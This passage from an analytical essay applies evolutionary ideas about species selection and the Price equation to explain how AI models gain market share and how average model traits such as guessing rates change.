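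This evidence is limited because the tree includes only about ten of as many as 150 living species, and the Atlantic average comes from seven shells. Sang and colleagues add that the present difference could have arisen through change within lineages, if each Atlantic lineage evolved larger eggs, or through sorting, if the lineages with small eggs died out. Telling these apart will require fossil larval shells placed on a family tree. Conversion is also not always irreversible, since at least one other group of sea snails seems to have regained feeding larvae.

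### Selection of and selection for

Even when selection has occurred, many traits change in frequency and only some of them cause the change. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984, quoted on the blog Hodges' Model, 2017), the philosopher Elliott Sober explained this with his young son's toy, a closed cylinder with several plastic discs stacked inside it. The holes in the discs get smaller from top to bottom. When the child puts balls of different sizes in at the top and shakes the toy, the smallest balls fall to the bottom and the larger ones stop higher up.

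In Sober's toy, balls of the same size also have the same colour. If the smallest balls are green, shaking the toy collects the green balls at the bottom. This is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because whether a ball falls through the holes depends on its size, not its colour. Jablonski uses the term hitchhiking for the same effect among species, where a trait spreads or declines because it happens to accompany another trait that affects their survival or speciation.

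Shaking the toy again cannot show whether size or colour determines which balls reach the bottom, because each size of ball has its own colour. To find out, the child could look at the holes or repaint some of the balls. If half the small balls were painted red, they would collect at the bottom with the small green ones. A popular AI model likewise differs from its rivals in many ways, so its success alone does not show which difference attracted users.

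Among the antelopes, selection for certain ways of using resources led some groups of species to grow and others to stay small. In *Stephen Jay Gould on species selection*, Lieberman and Vrba (2005) use Sober's terms to class cases like this as selection "of" species. They speak of selection "for" only when the trait that matters belongs to the species itself.

Shaking the toy does not change which balls it contains. Sober's distinction identifies the property that brought the green balls to the bottom, but it does not explain where the balls came from. Whether filtering a fixed set like this should be called evolution is a separate dispute.

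### How strict the word "selection" should be

Lieberman and Vrba call a trait *emergent* if it exists at a given level but not at the levels below. Their example is a leopard, which has spots although its individual cells do not. Similarly, a species can have a population structure made up of many isolated groups, while a single animal has no population structure. An *aggregate* trait is a simple statistic of the members, such as their average body size. Under Vrba's definition, species selection requires an emergent species trait that daughter species can inherit and that affects how often species split or die out.

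Lloyd and Gould (1993), in *Species selection on variability*, proposed a weaker test. The trait may be emergent or aggregate, so long as it is correlated with the fitness of the species, and that fitness is not just the average fitness of its members. Suppose two antelope species have steady populations, so the average animal in each just replaces itself. If one species splits every million years and the other never does, they differ in fitness as species, although their animals are equally fit on average. Lloyd and Gould call this species-level fitness *emergent fitness*. To avoid counting the same effect twice, they attribute to the higher level only the part of the outcome that selection at the lower level doesn't explain.

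Lloyd and Gould's main example was another group of sea snails, the volutes. Some volute species tolerated a narrow range of conditions and others a broad one. The narrow species generally brooded their young, so their populations became isolated and often split into new species. They also died out more often, but they split fast enough to make up for it, and eventually only narrow species remained. Gould had described this as species selection in 1982. Critics could answer that the isolation came from the habits of individual larvae, which would make the result a by-product, as in the antelope case. Lloyd and Gould replied that the narrow lineages as a whole contained more genetic variety, which made it more likely that some descendant would survive. They presented this as a testable hypothesis.

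The two definitions give different answers for some cases:

| Case | Vrba's test: a trait of the species | Lloyd and Gould's test: fitness of the species |
|---|---|---|
| African antelopes | Fails, because resource use is a trait of the animals | Passes, because specialist species multiply faster |
| Turritellid snails | Fails as the main explanation, because conversion can account for the trend | Not shown, because larval type has no demonstrated effect on speciation |
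| Volute snails | Depends on whether isolation counts as a trait of the species or of its larvae | Passes, if narrow species did multiply faster |
| A variable species that outlasts a uniform one | Passes, if the variability passes to daughter species | Passes |

The antelopes show the difference between the definitions most clearly, because both sides can accept the same account of what happened and still disagree about what to call it. For the turritellids, the family tree matters much more than the disagreement over definitions. Even the weaker test requires one larval type to make species multiply faster, and the tree removed the main reason for thinking that it does. The volute argument relies on the same link between larvae and speciation, and Lloyd and Gould offered no family tree that would rule out repeated conversion in the volutes.

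The last row of the table comes from a thought experiment in which one species is nearly uniform and well adapted to a narrow environment, while another varies a great deal and is moderately adapted to several environments. When conditions change, the variable species is more likely to include some members that can cope. Lloyd and Gould treated variability as an aggregate trait and used the case to argue that Vrba's test was too narrow. Lieberman and Vrba replied in 2005 that Vrba had already, in 1989, counted inherited patterns of variability as emergent. Both sides therefore call this species selection, but for different reasons.

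They also objected that emergent fitness is too easy to find. In species that reproduce sexually, they argued, any inherited difference that causes nonrandom sorting of species involves species-level fitness, including the difference between the antelope groups. If every such case counts, emergent fitness cannot distinguish the cases in which a species' own traits caused the sorting. Lloyd and Gould wanted a broad definition so that one theory of selection at many levels could cover more of evolution.

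Gould took both sides at different times. Up to 1980 he used "species selection" much as Stanley did, for the pattern of unequal speciation and extinction. During the 1980s he accepted Vrba's stricter definition, though his 1982 paper blurred it by introducing a "broad sense" of the term. By 1990 he admitted that he vacillated, and in 1993 he settled on emergent fitness, which he still defended in his last major book in 2002. There he wrote that "no other subject in evolutionary theory has so engaged and confused me". Gould and Lloyd's 1999 paper credits Lloyd with persuading him, partly because fitness seemed closer to the logic of selection and partly because the fossil record rarely shows at which level a trait arose.

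Jablonski addresses the second worry in a practical way, by counting a trait as emergent if its evolutionary consequences do not depend on how lower levels produced it. In a 1959 experiment on fruit flies, selection for large wings worked equally well whether the flies grew bigger cells or more of them, so wing size was the trait under selection. The size of a species' geographic range also meets this criterion. Species with wide ranges tend to survive longer, whichever traits of their members allowed them to spread, and related species tend to have ranges of similar size. This makes range size a good candidate for species selection even in the strict sense.

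Biologists still use these terms differently. Jablonski reserves "strict-sense species selection" for such cases and uses "species sorting" for any difference in speciation or extinction that comes from the biology of the species or their members. His "species sorting" is narrower than Vrba and Gould's because it excludes chance. Verboom et al. (2020), who studied plants in South Africa's Cape region, use "species selection" broadly, to include the effects of any heritable trait on how fast groups diversify.

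### Selection and the origin of traits

Part of the disagreement comes from the expectation that selection should produce adaptations. Lloyd and Gould blame this expectation for a long neglect of selection above the level of organisms. In 1966 the biologist George Williams attacked the idea that groups evolve adaptations for their own benefit, and many biologists took his argument to mean that groups could not undergo selection at all. Gould and Lloyd later separated the two claims because they thought that species often undergo selection as units but seldom evolve adaptations of their own.

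Richard Dawkins accepted that species selection was possible but doubted its importance, because he mainly wanted a theory of evolution to explain complex structures such as hearts and eyes. R. A. Fisher had earlier argued that organisms are born so much more often than new species form that selection among species could achieve little by comparison. Lloyd and Gould answered that the number of births matters less if most species barely change while they exist. Trends across many species would then depend mainly on which species survive and split into new ones.

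That reply is more about how traits spread than how they are built. Jablonski accepts that sorting among species is generally too slow to build a wing, but it can determine how many species have wings. To tell whether such sorting is selection, a by-product or chance, we need to know why winged species survived or split more often. None of these three possibilities explains how the first wings arose.

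## Why one AI model gains share over another

Model C could have risen to 80 percent of the invented market for several reasons. Vrba and Gould's levels apply to this case if we place the firm that owns a model above the model and the applications that run on it below.

| Cause | Where it acts | How C could have gained |
|---|---|---|
| Better or faster answers, or a lower running cost | The model (selection among models) | Users try all three models and stay with C |
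| Distribution deals, default placement, subsidies or spare computing capacity | The firm (a cause from above) | A phone maker installs C on every handset |
| Growth of an application or agent that happens to use the model | The application (a cause from below) | A homework app built on C triples its customers |
| Copying other users, or luck | No particular trait (herding and drift) | C tops a popularity ranking in its first week, and newcomers pick the leader |

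A low price can reflect a low running cost, which depends largely on the model, or an owner's decision not to pass on the full cost. Anyone with enough hardware can sell access to an open-weight model, so competition between sellers pushes its price towards the running cost. The owner of a closed model faces less of this pressure. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that, weighted by use, open-weight prices on OpenRouter changed in 10.5 percent of weeks and closed ones in 0.9 percent. A cheap open-weight model is therefore probably cheap to run, while a cheap closed model may have an owner willing to lose money on it.

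Applications also make the categories harder to separate. A developer may choose C for its quality, but after that, C's traffic from the application depends on how well the application sells.

### Usage in 2025 and 2026

The largest public study of model use is Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*. It covers 380 trillion tokens processed through OpenRouter between January 2024 and April 2026, with daily figures for each account and model version. OpenRouter handles roughly 2 percent of the world's tokens by their estimate, and developers are probably overrepresented among its customers.

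Leading models lose their position quickly. According to Demirer and colleagues, the ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60 percent of tokens, up from about 30 percent in September. None of the ten had been on the market in February. Developers stay in the lead longer than their models do. Late in the period that Borri and colleagues studied, only 35 percent of the top ten models by tokens were still in the top ten twelve weeks later, compared with 85 percent of the top ten developers. When models were ranked by requests, which long prompts do not inflate, 80 percent stayed in the top ten.

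Between the start of 2024 and April 2026, token use became less concentrated while spending became more concentrated. At the start, token use was about as concentrated as it would be among nine equally popular models, and by the end it was about as concentrated as among thirty. Spending went from the equivalent of five equal developers to three. At the end of the period, open-weight models had 48 percent of the tokens but only 15 percent of the spending.

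Much of the recent growth in open-weight use went to Chinese models. A CNBC investigation, which Park summarised for Forkast in 2026, found that these models processed 4.5 percent of the tokens US companies used on OpenRouter in the first half of 2025, and 46 percent in their best week by mid-2026. They cost 60 to 90 percent less than the leading American models.

Other records show a similar shift among open-weight models:

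- Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60 percent of all downloads from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).
- China's share of newly published adaptations of open models rose from 10 percent in November 2023 to 70 percent in February 2026, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026).
- In research papers that used a single family of models, Alibaba's Qwen made up half of the open-weight choices, as *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports.

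Downloads and papers are only rough guides to use, since one downloaded file may serve millions of requests or none.

Figures for consumer chatbots vary even more with the unit. In June 2026 the analytics firm Sensor Tower put ChatGPT at 46.4 percent of the market, Google's Gemini at 27.7 percent and Claude at 10.3 percent (Monavista Daily, *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude*, 2026). These percentages match the services' relative numbers of active users. But ChatGPT had an estimated 81 percent of web and app sessions across six chatbots that September (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026). Both could be right if people open ChatGPT far more often than its rivals. Neither set of figures measures the share of a single type, because the companies change the models behind these names.

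### After a release or a price cut

Demirer and colleagues plotted the daily traffic of popular models for 20 days before and after several launches on OpenRouter. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost as much traffic as the new model gained, while traffic to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Three months later, Claude 4 Sonnet took traffic from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same way.

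The switch from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4 is probably the best evidence in the study for selection among models. Both had the same owner and the same price, so neither a subsidy nor a stronger brand explains the switch. Some customers may have moved only because an application switched them to the newest version. Others stayed with 3.7, which kept substantial traffic after Claude 4 was released.

xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 is a different case. It gained a very large share within a week of its release in August 2025, helped by subsidised prices and deals with coding applications, one of which offered it free. These are firm-level causes, although programmers presumably would not have kept using a bad model even for nothing. The other leading models kept growing or shrinking much as before, so Grok gained share mainly by adding traffic. The open-weight share of tokens fell from 45 percent in August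 to 25 percent in December, which Demirer and colleagues attribute to popular closed models from xAI such as this one. A subsidy for one model may thus have helped to reverse what looked like a general move to open weights.

Gemini 2.0 Flash also added traffic without visibly taking it from rivals. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, by contrast, the share of customers using the two most popular existing models fell steeply as soon as GPT-4o arrived in May 2024. Azure's customers had fewer models to choose from, and nearly all the widely used ones came from OpenAI. A platform's selection of models is itself a firm-level cause of a model's share, since a model that Azure does not sell has no share there, however good it is.

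None of these launches was an experiment. Demirer and colleagues say they would ideally give a random group of users access to a new model and withhold it from the rest. Without that, a jump in traffic could be due to another event in the same week or to the withdrawal of an older model.

Price cuts offer less evidence because they are rare. Most closed models keep their launch price. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, found that the posted prices of individual models barely changed between August 2025 and February 2026, and had to pool models into groups to estimate demand. Developers mostly compete on price by releasing a new, cheaper model, which also changes the quality. Price is not the only factor that determines share, because open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores but still had only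 a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. The scores may miss something that customers value, or customers may distrust open models for reasons such as privacy.

### Customers who use several models

Selection among models works best when customers compare them. Borri and colleagues report that the average OpenRouter account has used more than five models, and that 70 percent of accounts have used at least two providers. But in April 2026, only 36 percent of applications used more than one model, and the typical application sent all its tokens to a single model.

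The Azure records show a similar pattern. The share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to about 50 percent in mid-2025. Most of these firms still sent over 90 percent of their tokens to a single model, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation rather than a lasting division of work among models.

A developer may compare several models once and then send months of traffic to the winner. The developer's application can double in size without anyone comparing the models again. The model's share then rises because of growth at the level of the individual application.

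### A simulated marketplace

In a simulation, researchers can remove brands, prices and distribution deals and see what else affects a model's share. Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, did this with seven fixed models. They first gave each model 500 factual questions and scored its answers. Qwen3 scored highest, with 60 points out of 100, followed by Kimi K2.5 with 43. DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 both scored about 28, and the other three scored lower.

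The market had ten simulated users, each with preferences among the models. At every step, five of them received a question and chose a model, usually one they already favoured but occasionally another. Users became more likely to return to a model after a correct answer and less likely after a wrong one. Six models competed for the first 100 of the simulation's 200 steps, and then a seventh joined.

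| Share of questions, steps 101–200 | Qwen3 joins late | DeepSeek joins late |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 36.0% | 57.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 29.4% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.3 | 5.6% | 4.6% |
| Other three models | 17.4% | 9.8% |

Qwen3 won a much larger share when it was present from the start than when it joined late, although it was the same model in both runs. It still led the market after joining late, with 36 percent, all of it taken from the weaker models. Kimi held 29.4 percent both before and after Qwen3 arrived, presumably because its users were satisfied and seldom tried Qwen3.

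Kim and colleagues conclude that new models struggle to gain their expected share in a market that one rival already dominates. The results for DeepSeek give this little support. DeepSeek's share was 12.0 percent when it joined late and 11.6 percent when it was present from the start, both close to the 13 percent it would have had if shares were proportional to test scores. Their evidence for an early advantage comes mainly from Qwen3, but that comparison is imperfect because a late entrant's share includes the period when users were just discovering it, and the two runs started with different sets of rivals. With only ten users, chance could also have made a large difference.

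DeepSeek had more than twice Llama's share in both runs, although their scores were nearly equal. Early luck could produce such a gap, but so could some difference that the score does not measure. Repeating the simulation many times would help to distinguish these explanations, because if the gap were due to luck, Llama should come out ahead about as often as DeepSeek.

The researchers also propose measuring retention, the fraction of a user's next choices that go to a model after the user first tries it. A specialised model could have a small share and high retention. Their experiment reports shares and concentration rather than retention, but Borri and colleagues give retention figures for real users on OpenRouter. Among accounts that tried one of five leading developers, between 6 and 13 percent were still using that developer's models in the twelfth week. Anthropic had the highest rate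 and Meta the lowest. For individual models, the rate was about 5 percent for both closed and open-weight models. Retention alone does not show whether customers stay because the model is good or because switching is a nuisance.

### Traits that spread with a cheap model

Suppose one company sells a model called Careful for $5 per million tokens, and another sells one called Cheap for 50 cents. When Careful lacks the answer to a question, it guesses 10 percent of the time and otherwise outputs "I don't know." Cheap guesses 60 percent of the time. Buyers consider only price and performance on routine work, and the two models do that work equally well.

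If Cheap's share rises from 20 to 70 percent, the average rate of guessing rises from 20 to 45 percent, even though no buyer wanted more guessing. In Sober's terms, this is selection for a low price and selection of guessing. Flattery could spread the same way, especially where the person who picks the model isn't the person who talks to it. A shop that installs a customer-service chatbot sees the monthly bill but may not see how often the chatbot agrees with mistaken customers.

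Cheap gains share because of its price, but comparing shares with guessing rates could wrongly suggest that users prefer guessing. The two explanations predict different results if a third company releases a model as cheap as Cheap and as honest as Careful. If price is the cause, guessing would no longer have an advantage and could become rare again. If users preferred confident guesses, the new model would have trouble gaining share even at the same price. Flattery may be closer to this second case, since some people enjoy agreement and missed GPT-4o's warmth when OpenAI replaced it.

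Token shares matter more than revenue shares here because they better reflect how much text people receive from each model. On OpenRouter in April 2026, open-weight models accounted for nearly half of all tokens but only about a seventh of spending, so revenue shares would understate the reach of a trait found only in those models.

### Evidence that would separate the causes

The most direct way to test the effect of price is to change it while keeping the model the same. Open-weight models nearly allow this, because several companies often sell the same weights at different prices. Demirer and colleagues compared sellers of the same model on the same day, controlling for lasting differences between sellers. A 10 percent higher price was associated with about 10 percent fewer tokens. Borri and colleagues repeated the analysis with OpenRouter's own records and found no clear effect under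 equally strict controls, so the question remains open. OpenRouter's software also often picks the seller itself, partly by price, so any effect would partly reflect the software's choices rather than customers' choices.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that sellers of the same weights also differ considerably in speed, maximum prompt length and handling of errors, as well as in price. Even a perfect version of this test would show only how customers choose between sellers. To learn why one model gains on another, we would need a model's owner to change its price at random times or for randomly chosen customers.

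Blind comparisons remove the effects of brand, price and default placement. Arena-style websites already run them by showing a user answers from two anonymous models and asking for a vote on the better one. If C lost most blind votes but still had 80 percent of the market, its answers would be a poor explanation for its success. If C won, voters might have preferred its accuracy or its flattery. Developers could find out which by testing two versions of C that differ only in how readily they agree. As Kim and colleagues point out, these sites are also limited because people on them never choose a provider and so cannot develop loyalty to one.

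Selling one model under two brands, with the same price and service, would isolate the effect of the name on use. Nobody appears to have published such a test for AI models. OpenRouter unintentionally did something similar when it offered GPT-4.1 for free under the name Optimus Alpha before OpenAI announced it. But the model got OpenAI's name and a price at the same time, so either could have caused a change in use.

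We can test whether chance alone could explain changes in share by comparing the record with a model in which traits have no effect. In the simplest version, which geneticists call the Wright–Fisher model, each customer in every round copies the choice of a random customer from the round before. The size of the chance changes depends heavily on the number of independent customers. If an AI model starts with a 20 percent share, that share will typically drift by about 0.2 percentage points over 25 rounds with a million equal customers, but by about 19 points with a hundred. OpenRouter has millions of accounts, but a few large applications may account for much of the traffic, so the effective number of independent customers could be far smaller. Nobody seems to have run this test on AI usage, and doing so would require estimating how many customers choose independently.

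Chance is also a less likely explanation when the same shift appears in separate groups of users, because drift in one group would not normally match drift in the others. For example, Chinese open-weight models have grown in both business traffic and new model adaptations, and researchers often choose them too. Herding could still link these groups, because developers and researchers read the same news and rankings.

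Herding is hard to recognise from market shares alone. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), language-model agents in a simulated freight market crowded onto one carrier on the first day because they shared the same preferences. They could not have been copying earlier choices, since the market had no history yet. To test for herding, a service such as OpenRouter could show a popularity ranking to some customers and hide it from others, then check whether the first group chose the leading models more often.

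## Separating shifts between models from changes within them

The average behaviour of the AI models in use can change because people switch models or because the models themselves change. Both can happen at once, and they can cancel out. If customers switch to chatbots that guess more while every developer makes its chatbot guess less, the average may not change. In 1970 the geneticist George Price published an equation that splits the change in any average into these two parts.

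### The Price equation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the equation in this form:

WΔZ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢΔzᵢ)

In biology, wᵢ is the number of offspring that an organism leaves. For AI models, the symbols have these meanings:

- zᵢ is a trait of model i at the start, such as how often it guesses, and Δzᵢ is the change in that trait by the end.
- wᵢ is the model's growth factor, which is its use at the end divided by its use at the start.
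- Z is the average trait, with each model counted in proportion to its share of use, and ΔZ is the change in that average.
- W is the average growth factor, which equals the growth of the whole market.
- E is an average over the models, again in proportion to their starting shares.
- Cov is the covariance. It is positive if models with more of the trait tend to grow faster, and negative if they tend to grow more slowly.

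To derive the equation, let pᵢ be model i's share at the start and pᵢ′ its share at the end. The change in the average is:

ΔZ = Σ pᵢ′(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) − Σ pᵢzᵢ = Σ (pᵢ′ − pᵢ)zᵢ + Σ pᵢ′Δzᵢ

A model's share grows by its own growth factor divided by the market's, so pᵢ′ = pᵢwᵢ/W. Substituting this and multiplying through by W gives:

WΔZ = Σ pᵢ(wᵢ − W)zᵢ + Σ pᵢwᵢΔzᵢ

The sum containing wᵢ − W is the covariance, and the sum containing Δzᵢ is the average E(wᵢΔzᵢ). Dividing each by W gives a between-model part and a within-model part, which add up to ΔZ. If no model changes, the within-model part is zero, and ΔZ comes entirely from the shift in shares that the replicator equation describes.

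### Four models that guess at different rates

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has a test called *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 factual questions in six subject areas. One of its scores is a guessing rate, the percentage of wrong answers among the questions that a model either got wrong or declined to answer. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it reported 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

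The guessing rates in this table are real and the shares are invented:

| Model | Guessing rate | Share before | Share after | Effect on the average, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 40% | 20% | −3.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 30% | 20% | −0.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 20% | 30% | −3.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 10% | 30% | −7.4 |
| Average or total | 41.2%, then 26.3% | 100% | 100% | −14.9 |

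The average guessing rate falls from 41.2 to 26.3 percent even though no model has changed. Each number in the last column is the model's change in share multiplied by the difference between its guessing rate and the old average. Argon accounts for half of the fall because it gained the most share and its rate was far below average.

Now suppose that Anthropic also gets Claude Opus 5.5 to guess less, without new weights, so that its rate drops from 50 to 40 percent. The within-model part is the 10-point drop multiplied by the model's final share of 20 percent, or −2.0 points, so the average ends at 24.3 percent. If the model had kept its original 30 percent of the market, the same improvement would have lowered the average by 3.0 points.

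The average is only a rough guide to how many wrong answers people receive. If two models both have a guessing rate of 50 percent, but one answers 80 percent of questions correctly and the other 40 percent, the first gives a wrong answer to 10 percent of all questions and the second to 30 percent. Real users also ask easier or harder questions than those on the test.

### Adding a term for new models

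Price's equation compares each model at the end with the same model at the start. *The Nature and Units of Social Selection* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2006) quotes a definition from Price in which every member of the earlier set has a counterpart, possibly empty, in the later one. A retired model therefore fits the equation with a growth factor of zero, but a newly released model doesn't, because it had no guessing rate at the start and calculating its growth factor would require dividing by zero.

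We can solve this by adding a third part, which sums over the new models only:

Σ pᵢ′(zᵢ′ − Z)

Here zᵢ′ is the new model's trait at the end and Z is still the average at the start. Suppose a fifth model with a guessing rate of 20 percent enters the original four-model market and takes a quarter of all use, drawing from each existing model in proportion to its size. The average falls from 41.2 to 35.9 percent. The four older models and their relative sizes have not changed, so the between-model and within-model parts are both zero. The new model accounts for the whole change of 0.25 × (20 − 41.2) = −5.3 points.

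Whether a change counts as entry depends on what counts as one type. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* reports a guessing rate of 88 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had a rate 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. This was a large change within one type if "Gemini Pro" is the type, but an exit and an entry if each set of weights is its own type. If the product line had a tenth of the market throughout, the switch would have lowered the market's average guessing rate by 3.8 points under either definition.

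A corrected measurement can also look like a change within a model. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent, on a different measure from the one Artificial Analysis uses. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI changed the figure to 2 percent a few hours later. The same edit lowered the figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2 to 9.4 percent. OpenAI described the edits as fixes to its estimates. Anyone who compared the earlier figures with the later ones as if they were separate tests would record an improvement in two models that had not changed.

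### What a covariance leaves open

The Price equation holds by arithmetic, whatever caused the numbers. A non-zero covariance means that models with more of a trait grew at a different rate from models with less of it. In Vrba and Gould's terms, this is sorting, which may or may not be selection.

In the four-model example, both models that gained share belong to Google, so the covariance between guessing and change in share could come from a distribution deal or from the public growing tired of made-up answers.

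Luck is hard to rule out with so few models. Ranking the four models by growth gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by guessing rate. If all orders were equally likely, this would happen by chance once in 24 times, so someone who checked fifty unrelated traits would expect about two of them to show the same exact reversal.

Hodgson and Knudsen are not entirely consistent about what counts as selection. In their appendix, they state that selection is present whenever the covariance differs significantly from zero. In their main text, they insist that selection is always a causal claim and that differences in survival alone are only sorting. I think the main text is right, because a significance test can make chance an unlikely explanation for a shift between models, but it cannot show whether the cause was a preference for honest answers or a distribution deal.

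The philosopher Samir Okasha separates chance from selection by splitting each growth factor into an expected part and a deviation from it. The trait's covariance with expected growth measures selection, and its covariance with the deviations measures drift. This helps only if we know what growth to expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case in which one type of organism leaves 6 offspring in warm years and 4 in cold ones, while another type does the reverse. Starting from equal numbers, a single warm year raises the first type's share from 50 to 60 percent. A biologist who could predict the weather would attribute all ten points to selection, while one who could not would expect 5 offspring from each type and attribute them to drift.

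The size of the covariance also doesn't measure how strong a cause is. Like the variance in fitness, it shrinks once one model dominates the market, even if that model's advantage stays the same.

### Productivity in factories and shops

Economists have used similar accounting since the early 1990s to find out where productivity growth comes from. An industry's productivity is the average productivity of its plants, weighted by size. It can rise because plants improve, because production shifts from less productive plants to more productive ones, or because new plants replace old ones.

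Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, applied this to American manufacturing using census records of individual plants. They split growth among continuing plants into three parts:

- The *within* part is each plant's own improvement multiplied by its starting share.
- The *between* part is each plant's change in share multiplied by how far its starting productivity was above or below the industry average.
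- The *cross* part is each plant's improvement multiplied by its change in share, so it is positive if the plants that improve are also the ones that grow.

If no plants open or close, the between part equals Price's covariance divided by W. The within and cross parts add up to Price's within-model part. In the Claude Opus 5.5 example, the within part would be −3.0 points and the cross part +1.0, because the model improved while losing share.

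Foster and colleagues also used a second method, which weights each plant by the average of its starting and final shares, so it has no separate cross part. The table gives the results of both methods for 1977 to 1987. *Multifactor productivity* means output relative to labour, capital and materials combined.

| Measure and method | Total growth | Within plants | Between plants | Cross | Entry and exit |
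|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multifactor productivity, starting shares | 10.2% | 48% | −8% | 34% | 26% |
| Multifactor productivity, average shares | 10.2% | 65% | 10% | none | 25% |
| Output per hour, starting shares | 21.3% | 77% | 8% | −14% | 29% |
| Output per hour, average shares | 21.3% | 70% | 0% | none | 30% |

Shifts among continuing plants explain little of the growth in any row. They added at most about 1.7 percentage points to growth in output per hour over the decade. The larger cross part in the top row does not change this, because it depends on plants improving and would have been zero if every plant had stayed as it was in 1977.

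The cross part changes sign between the two measures because they define a plant's share in different units. For multifactor productivity, it is the plant's share of the industry's output, and plants that became more productive usually sold more. For output per hour, it is the plant's share of hours worked, and improving plants often cut staff. In steel, an extreme case, the average steelworker worked at a mill with 7,000 employees in 1980 and one with 4,000 by 1985, while the surviving mills became much more productive. Measuring AI use raises a similar problem, since a model's token use can rise while its revenue falls in the same month.

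Errors in the data can produce the same pattern. If a plant overstates its hours in one year, its share of hours looks too high and its output per hour too low. When it reports correctly the next time, it appears to improve while shrinking. The method that uses average shares reduces this effect, but it also makes it harder to distinguish plants that improved from plants that grew.

Foster and colleagues compared their results with earlier studies from several countries. The share of productivity growth that came from within plants varied widely:

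| Country and period | Coverage | Measure | Within plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1972–87 | 23 manufacturing industries | Multifactor | 37% |
| Taiwan, 1981–91 | 9 manufacturing industries | Multifactor | 94% on average, median 63% |
| Colombia, 1978–86 | 5 manufacturing industries | Multifactor | 100% |
| Israel, 1979–88 | All manufacturing | Labour | 83% |

These figures are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different weights and measured change over intervals of one to five years. The results also vary with the business cycle. With average shares, improvement within American plants accounted for about 80 percent of multifactor productivity growth when the economy was expanding and about 50 percent around recessions, when reallocation contributed more. Foster, Grim and colleagues later compared several ways of measuring reallocation and found that its role was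 significant under all of them but varied in size.

In *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*, by contrast, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found that virtually all the growth in labour productivity in American retail in the 1990s came from more productive new stores displacing much less productive ones that closed. Continuing stores contributed almost nothing overall.

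One possible reason is that a factory can install new machines at its existing site, while new ways of running a shop often come with a new building. Economists have modeled the extreme case, in which only new plants can adopt new technology and all growth therefore comes from entry and exit. A study that counted chains instead of stores would also find less entry, because a new branch adds a store but not a chain. The branch may be copying methods that the chain already uses elsewhere.

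### Why AI may differ

A model with fixed weights is close to the case in which only new plants can adopt new technology. Its developer can change the software around it, but cannot add later training to it without making a new model. Apart from such software changes, the within-model part is zero, so the average can change only through shifts among existing models or through entry and exit.

New AI models also enter the market much faster than new manufacturing plants. In 1987, plants that had opened after 1977 produced 21 percent of American manufacturing output. In December 2025, all the models in OpenRouter's top ten were less than a year old. In one week of September 2026, Artificial Analysis published articles on new models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Ant Group.

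Shifts among existing models could still matter more for AI than they did for factories. A successful factory needs more land, machines and trained staff to double its output, while an AI company can load the same weights onto more computers. AI models can also differ widely in a single trait. The guessing rates in the example range from 4 to 59 percent, so a large shift in shares cut the average by more than a third. In American manufacturing, plants that later closed were only about 4 percent less productive in 1977 than those that survived, so replacing them with surviving plants gained less.

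A large shift is possible only if customers choose models based on the trait or something correlated with it. Higher productivity directly lowers a factory's costs, yet the more productive plants gained little market share. A low guessing rate gives a model no such automatic advantage. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that most tests of factual knowledge have rewarded guessing, because they credit correct answers and don't penalize wrong ones. Buyers who rely on such tests could move towards models that guess more.

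The length of the period also affects the answer. In American manufacturing, plants opened within the past year had about 1 percent of jobs, while those opened within the past ten years had 26 percent. Entry therefore contributes little in studies of annual change and a lot over a decade. For AI models, almost any change in average behaviour during a week with no major release would come from customers switching between existing models, but over a year most of the change could come from models that did not exist at the start.

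## Whether filtering a fixed set counts as evolution

In a week when no company releases a new model, customers can only switch between existing ones. Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether sorting a fixed set like this counts as evolution, partly because some define selection more broadly than others.

### Price's general definition

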